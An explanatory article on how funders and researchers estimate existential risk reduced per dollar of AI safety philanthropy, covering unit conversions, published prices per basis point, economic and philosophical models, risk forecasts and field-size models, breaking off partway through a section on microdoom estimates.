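# Estimates of existential risk reduction per philanthropic dollar spent on AI safety

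## What a basis point per billion dollars measures

Basis points per billion measures the cost-effectiveness of spending meant to reduce existential risk. It gives the expected fall in that risk, in hundredths of a percentage point, per billion dollars spent. Existential risk is the probability, over some stated period, of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Some philanthropists think that advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe, and they fund AI safety work, which includes technical research on keeping AI systems under control, policy work, and training people to do both. Guesses at how much risk this work removes per billion dollars have circulated among funders and researchers since at least 2021, when the researcher Linch Zhang asked how many dollars a basis point of risk reduction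 was worth.

### Units and conversions

The reduction is always absolute. If a programme of work cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, the relative reduction is a half and the absolute reduction is ten percentage points. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% also halves it but removes only one percentage point. The absolute change is what matters when counting the good done, because it is the chance that the work prevents an existential catastrophe.

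People often start by guessing what fraction of the risk a project would remove, because a thousandth of the danger is easier to imagine than a tiny absolute probability. Converting that fraction to basis points requires a baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if the spending does not happen. Removing a thousandth of the risk comes to 5 basis points if the baseline is 50%, but only a tenth of a basis point if it is 1%. Two people who agree on the fraction can therefore differ fiftyfold in their estimates in basis points.

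The basis point comes from finance, where it measures interest rates. It is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, so the fall from 20% to 10% is 1,000 basis points. A smaller unit, the microdoom, is a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. It appears mostly in simple models of the effect of one more AI safety career.

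If one basis point costs D dollars, then

- a billion dollars buys 10⁹/D basis points, and
- one dollar buys a probability of 10⁻⁴/D.

Take a price of $500 million per basis point. A billion dollars then buys 2 basis points, and a single dollar buys a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹³, or 2 in 10 trillion. The same arithmetic for a few other prices gives:

| Price of one basis point | Basis points per billion dollars | Microdooms per million dollars | Probability per dollar |
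|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | 1 | 1 in 1 trillion |
| $500 million | 2 | 0.2 | 2 in 10 trillion |
| $1 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| $10 billion | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 trillion |

Some people compare this kind of giving to Pascal's mugging because it involves probabilities like those in the last column. In Pascal's mugging, paying for a tiny chance of a vast benefit has a higher expected value than refusing, but seems absurd.

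The conversion assumes that every basis point costs the same, which can only be true for small reductions in risk. A risk of 20% contains 2,000 basis points. At $500 million each, removing all of them would cost $1 trillion, and there is no reason to think the last would cost the same as the first.

### Why anyone wanted the unit

The good done by making a catastrophe less likely is roughly the fall in its probability multiplied by the value of the future it would destroy. People disagree widely about that value. Someone who expects 10²⁰ people to live after us and someone who expects 10⁴⁰ will disagree about how many lives a grant saves in expectation. But they will agree that a project that lowers the risk by 3 basis points per billion dollars does three times as much good per dollar as one that lowers it by 1, because the value of the future multiplies both estimates and cancels out.

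Basis points per billion dollars can rank projects without an estimate of the size of the future only if the projects protect the same future and the donor thinks that future is worth having. The ranking is of no use to a donor who expects the coming centuries to hold more misery than happiness. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets also has to decide what a basis point is worth in lives or dollars, which depends on the size of the future unless the donor counts only people alive today.

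Because donors want to make that choice, the literature on extinction often mentions two global health organisations. GiveWell, founded in 2007, researches which health programmes in poor countries do the most good per dollar and recommends grants to them. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, and its cost per life saved is a common benchmark. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a software tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, to compare such programmes with existential risk projects on one scale. The tool is part of a series of studies that test the popular claim that anyone who maximises expected value must put existential risk ahead of everything else.

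A funder can also use the unit to set a funding bar, by choosing the highest price per basis point it will accept and funding whatever falls below that price. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere 2026) reviews ways of setting such a bar. The charity analysts SoGive had commissioned the report some years before Nuño Sempere posted it to a public forum. When posting it, Sempere remarked that the idiosyncrasies of funding institutions now made the effort look hardly worthwhile. That is one practitioner's opinion, but it suggests that grant committees don't simply fund whatever falls below the bar.

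### Choices behind every figure

A figure in basis points is an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand people has an expected value of ten lives saved. Someone who goes by expected value alone considers that gamble as good as saving ten people for certain.

A project "worth one basis point" on average could affect risk in very different ways. It could be certain to reduce the risk by one basis point, though it is hard to think of an AI safety project that works this way. It could have a 1% chance of reducing the risk by a full percentage point and a 99% chance of doing nothing. Or it could have a 2% chance of reducing the risk by a percentage point and a 1% chance of raising it by the same amount. In *Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities concluded that when nobody has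 much confidence in any particular scenario, it is hard to have much confidence in any particular estimate of what existential risk work is worth. Rethink Priorities also warns about comparing estimates from models with very different levels of uncertainty, which donors usually do when they compare two prices per basis point.

The estimate also depends on the period over which risk is measured. Suppose a project lowers the risk over the next ten years from 10% to 9%, and a world that survives the decade faces a 50% risk over the rest of the century. The project reduces risk by 100 basis points over the decade, but by only 50 over the century, from 55% to 54.5%, because half of the worlds it saves suffer a catastrophe later. The difference is small for people who think the danger is concentrated in a few years around the arrival of very capable AI, and large for those who expect it to continue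 indefinitely. Annual figures can instead understate a project's effect. A lasting reform that takes one basis point off each year's risk for a century reduces the total risk by nearly 100 basis points, provided the yearly risks are small.

Estimates also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Some cover only extinction, which can be measured in deaths. Others cover every existential catastrophe, including a future in which AI systems hold all the power and keep some humans alive without any say in what happens. If half of the existential risk from AI comes from outcomes short of extinction, and a project reduces every part of the risk by the same proportion, the extinction-only figure will be half the broader one. The broader definition also needs a cutoff for how much loss counts as existential. One version in use counts outcomes that permanently leave the future with less than half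 the value it could have had.

The last choice is between average and marginal effect. The average effect is the field's total risk reduction divided by its total spending, while the marginal effect is what the next dollar adds. If the first billion dollars reduces risk by 50 basis points and the second by 20, the average is 35 per billion, but a donor giving the third billion should probably expect fewer than 20. Donors need the marginal figure, though the average is usually easier to estimate. The gap between the two depends heavily on how much money the field already has.

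### How much money is already there

The biggest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It appears in older estimates as Open Philanthropy, its name until 2025 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*). According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

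A billion dollars is about one year of Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving at its 2026 pace, or six years at its 2024 pace. For comparison, the Against Malaria Foundation has raised $1.14 billion in its entire history and funded 474 million nets with it, according to the running totals beside its announcement *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Most of Coefficient Giving's money still goes to causes other than AI safety. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the funder's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

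The best tally for the field as a whole is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Its thirteen funders' expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. The 2026 total is uncertain. It counts some money twice, because certain funders give through others on the list. It also includes $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI. That figure is Manifund's own estimate, and the foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November. Another $200 million is based on a target that the donor advisers Longview Philanthropy gave on a hiring page they have since taken down. A fair estimate seems to be $1.5 billion, perhaps somewhat more. None of this includes the safety research that AI companies fund themselves, or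 the budgets of government institutes.

Most individual grants are tiny on this scale. The Long-Term Future Fund, which many older estimates use as their example of a funder of small projects, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million. It closed in August 2026, and its successor typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The five grants in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) ranged from $63,000 to $500,000. Applying a "per billion" figure to a $100,000 grant means scaling it down by a factor of 10,000.

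Fast growth in funding should lower the marginal effect, because funders take the best opportunities first. Reid makes this point about GiveWell, whose grants become less cost-effective at the margin as it receives more money. In AI safety, the short-run effect is less clear. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money given now creates opportunities for later money to do good, and it names its own staff time as the main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post for its AI teams, says the whole field has too few people who can find and vet projects. An outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund disagreed in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, arguing that evaluators' hours matter less than the field's ability to notice important ideas that others have underrated. On either view, people or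 judgement are scarce, so an extra dollar may do much less than the average dollar has done, unless it helps fix the shortage.

Much more money may be coming. The same hiring post describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the AI company Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company reaches a $2 trillion valuation, and that the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion. Neither sum is earmarked for AI safety. Anthropic says that much of its safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs. Still, even a small share of those sums would far exceed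 what the field spends now. A price per basis point should therefore be dated, because a marginal estimate from 2024 concerns the next dollar after $168 million from the main funder, while one from late 2026 concerns the next dollar after $1 billion.

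## What a basis point is worth and what funders say they would pay

Published prices for a basis point range from about $5 million to $20 billion. Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions. Sempere distinguishes three that he thinks donors often confuse.

The value of averting the risk is the number of people who would live multiplied by the value of a life, counting perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 or more for each healthy year. To find the price that would beat the best global health charities, a funder can do the same calculation but count each life at only about $5,000, because a donor can save one for roughly that much. The price a limited budget should accept depends on how much money there is and what it can buy, and hardly at all on the value of a life.

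Sempere uses headphones to explain the difference between what something is worth and what one should pay for it. He once estimated that a good pair gave him between $6,000 and $100,000 of value in mental health and productivity. He would pay $6,000 if he had no alternative, but excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying that much would be a waste. He suspects that donors have overvalued projects aimed at the long-term future by making this mistake. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets should use the highest price per basis point at which AI safety still beats global health, while one choosing between two AI safety projects should use the lowest price at which anyone can buy a basis point.

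### Counting only people alive today

With about 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one basis point saves about 820,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, saving that many people through GiveWell's best charities would cost $4.1 billion. AI safety spending that cuts the risk by 0.24 basis points per billion dollars therefore saves as many lives per dollar as those charities, even without counting people not yet born.

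Most of the prices that funders and researchers have named are well below $4.1 billion per basis point. At $100 million per basis point, saving a living person costs $122, and at $1 billion it costs $1,220. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) compared several causes by cost per life saved, counting only current lives. Its estimates were $375 for AI risk work, $1,000 for work against biological threats, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for global health. Animal welfare, converted into human lives, came to $450. The post concluded that these figures are roughly level given their uncertainty, so a donor who puts existential risk far ahead of everything else probably has to care about future people.

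One reply to *Prioritizing x-risks* was more optimistic. It put the break-even cost at $234 billion per percentage point of risk reduction, or $2.34 billion per basis point, which implies about $3,000 a life. Its writer thought that much money could cut the risk by a percentage point because the world was then spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities. Philanthropists now give about $1.5 billion a year to AI safety alone, but at that rate it would take about 150 years to give $234 billion.

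The break-even price shifts with a few assumptions:

- Malaria nets mostly save small children, while extinction kills people of every age. If a saved child gains 60 years and the average living person has 40 left, the break-even falls by a third, to about $2.7 billion.
- If half of the risk comes from catastrophes that leave people alive, a basis point saves 410,000 lives, and the break-even is about $2 billion.
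- AI safety work might also prevent disasters that kill millions without threatening humanity's future, which would raise the break-even.
- Someone who is nearly certain that everyone will die in five years should credit a malaria net with five years of extra life instead of 60. Nets then look far worse, and the break-even rises steeply.

Only the last of these could change the answer by more than a small factor, and few people hold that view. A donor might also reasonably want AI safety to beat nets by some margin, since GiveWell can draw on randomised trials, which are impossible for extinction risk.

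### What a country would pay for its own safety

US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people would pay for slightly more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By this standard, a one-basis-point (1 in 10,000) reduction in existential risk is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to the whole country.

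In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) used the $10 million figure to estimate what share of its income the United States should spend on the problem. He started with the response to Covid-19, in which Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to fight a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

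In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period, usually ten years. The person cares only about their own life. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar does as much good on safety as it would on consumption, which gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend just under 2% of its income.

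That shortcut treats η and the risk as fixed, although both change as spending rises. The full model makes the risk fall along a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α sets how fast spending removes it. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is a half. Jones chooses α so that spending an entire year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

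These shares look too high by the working paper's own accounting. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by 33 basis points. After adjusting for age and discounting, Jones values a remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption. The equations seem to include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If all ten years are counted as a cost, the best choice in the baseline case is to spend nothing, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending 1% of GDP then makes sense only if the risk is about 2.6% or more. At a risk of 5%, the lower of two median answers that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the best share is about 8%. The conclusion that the country should spend at least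 1% of GDP can therefore still hold, but only if the risk is larger than Jones assumed or there are cheaper ways to reduce it.

One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 200 times what philanthropists give to AI safety. Jones's sums are so large mainly because he asks what safety is worth to the people in danger, who value their own lives at 2,000 times the $5,000 it costs to save a stranger's life through a charity. He also assumes a whole country's income is available to spend. A $340 billion valuation is useful to a philanthropist with a billion dollars only as evidence that governments are neglecting the problem.

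Safety is also very expensive in his model. Spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, removes only 25 basis points of risk, so each one costs more than $1 trillion. If each one actually cost $1 billion, the country could remove all 50 removable basis points for $50 billion, less than 0.2% of one year's GDP.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and counting them can greatly raise the value of a basis point. When Jones adds one future generation, as large as today's population but with twice as much life ahead of each person, the stakes triple and his baseline share rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Counting every future generation requires an estimate of how many there will be, which depends on how dangerous later centuries are.

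The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that people who believe the risk is very high should often value reducing it less. He started from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

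v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Now lower this century's risk by an absolute amount f and leave later centuries alone. The chance of getting through this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + f, and the value of the whole future rises in the same proportion. The gain works out to fv/r. If each century is worth 8.2 billion lives, and a life again counts for $5,000, one basis point this century is worth:

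| Risk in every century | Expected lives saved by one basis point | Price that matches global health |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 million | $20.5 billion |
| 1% | 82 million | $410 billion |
| 0.1% | 820 million | $4.1 trillion |

For someone who expects a 20% existential risk in every century, a basis point of risk reduction is only five times as valuable when counting all future generations as when counting only people alive today. Even if humanity survived this century, it would face the same risk in each later one and would probably last only a few more centuries.

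Removing a given fraction of the risk saves fifty times as many basis points if the baseline risk is 50% as it does if the baseline is 1%, but under the same model it does equal good in both cases. If those risks recur in every century, each basis point is worth one-fiftieth as much in the more dangerous world. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, the same as halving a 2% risk.

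Thorstad modelled several ways the future could be more valuable. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. If every century is equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them is worth about five-ninths as much as the present century.

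The assumption that the danger is temporary makes the biggest difference. On this view, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad calculated that if the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1%, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, or 200 basis points, is worth 16 centuries of human life. That makes a single basis point worth about 650 million lives, or $3.3 trillion at $5,000 per life. If the perilous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, and a basis point is worth around $80 billion. Rethink Priorities has since built a more detailed model to test how much the case for reducing existential risk depends on assumptions like these.

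Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds few details about how that would cut the risk by the necessary factor of hundreds. He regards a growth model in which richer societies spend more on safety as the best argument for a time of perils. But in that model the risk comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction think it comes from new technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, although countries have a strong incentive to leave global problems to one another. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that all natural risks together come to 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6.

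He sets aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the period of danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage other risks. Many AI safety donors expect AI either to go badly wrong within a few decades or to give humanity the means to stay safe. For them, a basis point could be worth trillions. Donors who expect one dangerous technology after another should use a much lower figure. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview from January 2021, Coefficient Giving researcher Ajeya Cotra explained that without a later period of much greater safety, the effect of reducing risk today gets "washed out". She and her colleagues weren't convinced that reducing existential risk should come first in that case.

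### Prices that funders and researchers have named

Linch Zhang gave the best-known answer to what a funder should pay per basis point when several projects compete for the same money. In 2021, he was comfortable paying about $100 million for projects with robust estimates behind them, and about $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion he leaned slightly against funding a project immediately, but favoured more research and some seed money. Above $10 billion he opposed funding it. The top of his usual range, $100 million to $1 billion, is therefore a price he would probably refuse for now.

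Sempere describes Zhang's answer as a gut feeling about the pool of grants, and Zhang's own explanation fits that. Zhang had no model of how much risk any project removes. He knew of a project, which he declined to name, that people in the field had once thought not worth funding but later supported without much new evidence. He took its cost as a sign of where the funding bar was, then adjusted for his own possible bias towards the project and for how much money donors might have in the future. Other replies to his question were near $1 billion, which is some reassurance, though the respondents could see each other's numbers. Zhang later warned against relying on his own estimate.

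*.01% Fund* (Zhang, 2022) proposed a fund that would give between $30,000 and $10 million to new projects that could each lower existential risk by at least one basis point, at a total cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Zhang wanted applicants to aim higher and quantify their claims. The fund would judge projects by what they would achieve if everything went well, so a project with a one-in-ten chance of success could qualify and still cost ten times as much per basis point in expectation. Six months later, Zhang had no real plans to launch the fund. Although people now often apply his range to AI safety, he had meant it mainly for fields other than AI safety and AI governance, because he thought it was too unclear what would help in those two fields for the target to be of much use.

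Another reply to Zhang's 2021 question derived a similar price from a comparison with global health grants. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, had said he expected grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to be 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants from a comparable global health fund. The reply assumed that the health fund saved a life for $4,250 and that extinction would kill 8 billion people, so a basis point was worth 800,000 lives. Saving that many lives through the health fund would cost $3.4 billion. If the Long-Term Future Fund is 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, it buys a basis point for $34 million to $340 million.

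The writer called this method wrong. The calculation assumes the fund's cost-effectiveness and derives the price from it, so it can't be evidence that the fund is cost-effective. It also gives future generations no value. If Todd had included them in his comparison, each basis point would be worth far more than 800,000 lives, and the same multiple would imply a much higher price per basis point.

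Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, also gave the highest price. Sempere reports that Cotra, in the same 2021 interview, put its estimate at $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. In Cotra (2021), *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session soon afterwards, she said she was trying to find out how much risk reduction the "last long-termist dollar" would buy. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend its whole fortune on protecting the long-term future without running out of reasonable projects. The $200 trillion estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which could absorb a lot of money. Cotra meant it to be conservative, and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

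Open Philanthropy thought it could certainly find something worth doing at the $20 billion price, but it didn't expect to pay that much for AI safety. At that price, saving a person alive today costs about $24,400, nearly five times as much as through GiveWell's charities, so the pathogen research is more cost-effective than those charities only if future people count as well. Sempere points out that a funder might prefer the research to global health and still refuse to fund it because better ways of reducing existential risk are available.

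Rethink Priorities' figure describes a hypothetical project, though it sometimes appears in lists of funding bars. According to Sempere, the default settings of its cross-cause model assume that a project costing $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, with some chance of making things worse. Sempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which appears to be a mistake. If the 0.6% is an absolute reduction, it equals 60 basis points, at $133 million to $333 million each, which is within Zhang's range.

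### A floor and a ceiling

Sempere tried to improve on gut feeling by finding a price low enough that funders should always accept it and one high enough that they should always refuse it.

For the floor, he imagines funders of existential risk reduction spending all their money and bringing the risk to zero. That would be a good outcome, so they should be willing to pay at least their total funds divided by the total risk for a basis point. Say they have $10 billion and the risk is 20%, or 2,000 basis points. If they refused to pay more than $4 million for any basis point, eliminating the whole risk would take at most $8 billion, leaving at least $2 billion unspent. To spend all $10 billion, they have to pay at least $5 million for some basis points.

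Sempere estimated the available funds at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. On average, his estimate of the least a funder should be willing to pay is $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He thinks funders should eagerly pay that price if they can find it. In practice, the right limit is probably a good deal higher, because some of the risk may be impossible to remove at any price, which would leave more money for each basis point that can be removed.

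The floor rises with the money available, so Sempere's number is already out of date. If donors put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, the floor could be several times higher. Dividing $50 billion by a 20% risk, or 2,000 basis points, gives $25 million per basis point. A friend of Zhang's used nearly the same method in 2021, when some people thought $50 billion was available. After adjusting for the last dollar buying less than the average one, the friend arrived at a price only slightly below Zhang's. This suggests that much of the gap between Zhang's range and Sempere's floor comes from different assumptions about how much money is available and how steeply returns fall.

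Sempere bases his ceiling on the largest effort that humanity could plausibly make. He thinks the world might spend ten years of its entire output, about $1,000 trillion, to stop an asteroid that everyone could see coming, but AI, pandemics and nuclear war are too ambiguous to produce that much cooperation. For those risks, he imagines a vastly enlarged Manhattan Project employing 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each. Middle values of about 32 million people, 16 years and $63,000 give a total of roughly $32 trillion. If that effort cut the risk from 100% to zero, each of the 10,000 basis points would cost about $3.2 billion. His full range is $400 million to $23 billion per basis point.

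Sempere admits that a limit on what humanity could spend doesn't strictly limit what one donor should spend, since a small group that cares more about the future might rationally pay more. He argues that a project above the ceiling could never solve the problem even if the whole world joined in, which suggests gross inefficiency or something like Pascal's mugging. But the ceiling depends heavily on assuming that the initial risk is 100%. If the risk were 10%, the same $32 trillion would remove only 1,000 basis points, at $32 billion each. The ceiling is therefore strict for anyone who thinks the risk is modest, and a project that costs $5 billion per basis point isn't obviously absurd.

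The prices can all be converted into the cost of saving one person alive today, assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone:

| Source of the price | Price per basis point | Basis points per billion dollars | Cost per living person saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's floor | $5.4 million | 185 | $7 |
| Working back from Todd's claim | $34 million to $340 million | 2.9 to 29 | $41 to $415 |
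| Rethink Priorities' illustration | $133 million to $333 million | 3 to 7.5 | $160 to $410 |
| Zhang's range | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 | $122 to $1,220 |
| Sempere's ceiling | $3.2 billion | 0.3 | $3,900 |
| Matching GiveWell's charities | $4.1 billion | 0.24 | $5,000 |
| Cotra's pathogen research | $20 billion | 0.05 | $24,400 |

At every price except Cotra's, reducing existential risk by a basis point would be more cost-effective than malaria nets, even without counting future people. The dispute between AI safety and global health is then mostly about whether anyone can achieve that reduction at these prices. Counting future generations decides the comparison only if the true price is above about $4 billion.

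### How funders set their bars now

No major AI safety funder seems to have published a price per basis point in 2025 or 2026. Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund showed donors its funding bar by describing lightly fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for an independent AI safety researcher. Donors could judge from these whether similar projects deserved more money, but they would have had to guess how much each project reduced existential risk.

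According to Sempere, most grant evaluators rely on expert intuition, with an unwritten bar for funding. He sees little alternative for now because the field has too few people and tools to make better estimates. A published price might also tempt applicants to inflate their claims. One commenter on Zhang's proposed fund recalled that some funders liked ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, less because its estimates of its own cost-effectiveness seemed exaggerated.

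As a compromise, Sempere prefers to compare each proposal with something funders could readily fund more of, as GiveWell does when it compares charities with giving cash to poor people. He considered the Long-Term Future Fund as the benchmark but rejected it, partly because its grants varied so much in value from year to year and partly because the fund spent only about an hour on each grant. He chose technical AI safety research instead because he thought it could absorb more money and was unlikely to do harm.

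## Estimates that divide the whole field's effect

It is hard to guess how much one grant changes the chance of extinction, because the answer is too small to picture. The top-down method starts with a bigger quantity. It asks how much risk everyone working on AI safety removes between them, then gives each worker or dollar a share. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline risk.
2. Choose how much of that risk the whole field removes, either at its present size or at some larger size.
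3. Choose a curve that describes how the effect grows as the field grows.
4. Read off what one more worker adds, and divide by what a worker costs.

Sempere prefers this to modelling a single researcher, which would mean multiplying the chance that the person's research agenda makes sense by the chance that it prevents a catastrophe nobody else would have prevented. He finds the second probability too small to think about clearly.

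The careers group 80,000 Hours once guessed that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* turned this into a figure of $375 per life saved by assuming that the spending lasts 30 years and that the risk is 10%. On those assumptions, $3 billion reduces the risk by 10 basis points (1% of 10%), so each basis point costs $300 million. But 80,000 Hours didn't make clear whether it meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point. If it meant a percentage point, each basis point costs $30 million.

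Every estimate below depends on a guess at how much risk the field removes, which nobody has measured. By contrast, forecasters can at least debate the first step, and the salaries needed for the fourth are easy to look up.

### Baseline risk

The most careful forecasts of AI risk are several years old. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, published an estimate the same year. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of their questions, which 1,321 people answered.

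| Forecasters | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | AI catastrophe this century | 25% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
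| Attendees of a summit on existential security | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median), 34% (mean) |

The highest median is 66 times the lowest. Part of that gap arises because some estimates count disempowerment as well as extinction, but most of it is probably real disagreement. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question and argued with each other for months, yet their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

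There are reasons to distrust both ends of the range. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate, to at least 1.5%, when asked to suppose that AI as capable as humans would arrive by 2070, so the higher number is a better starting point for anyone who now assumes it will. The 2026 summit drew leaders and thinkers who work on existential risk, and people are more likely to choose that work if they think the danger is large. The median forecast among the 59 whose answers are public was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2033. One critic of the figures near 5% noticed that the tournament's background material listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts may have been reluctant to stray far from a number they had just read.

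Newer evidence is patchier. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) collected higher personal estimates in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The audience at a public event at Harvard averaged 50.5% beforehand. These people chose to speak up or to attend a talk about extinction, so their estimates can't replace a survey.

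Larger studies have started to measure other things. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests growing worry but doesn't provide a probability for a model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that forecasts catastrophes killing more than 10% of humanity, most of which would leave survivors.

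The people who made these forecasts presumably took into account the safety work they expected to happen. Their forecasts are therefore a suitable baseline for estimating the effect of an additional dollar, but too low for estimating the effect of the whole field, which requires the risk in a world where nobody does AI safety work.

### Three models measured in microdooms

Three simple models from 2023 estimate how many microdooms, or millionths of existential risk, one AI safety career removes. Their creator called them extremely naive, and they work only if the risk from AI is above 20%.

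The first model has diminishing returns. It supposes that a field of 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points of risk, and that the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. If N people work in the field, they remove

R(N) = 0.20 × ln N / ln 100,000.

The effect of one more person is the slope of this curve:

0.20 / (N × ln 100,000).

The natural logarithm of 100,000, the size of the ideal field, is about 11.5. With 350 workers, the model's rough estimate for 2023, one more career removes about 49 microdooms. A September 2025 count found about 1,100 people, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in other roles, which lowers the result to about 16 microdooms. The size of the ideal field affects the result much less. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million people only lowers the 2023 figure from 49 to 35.

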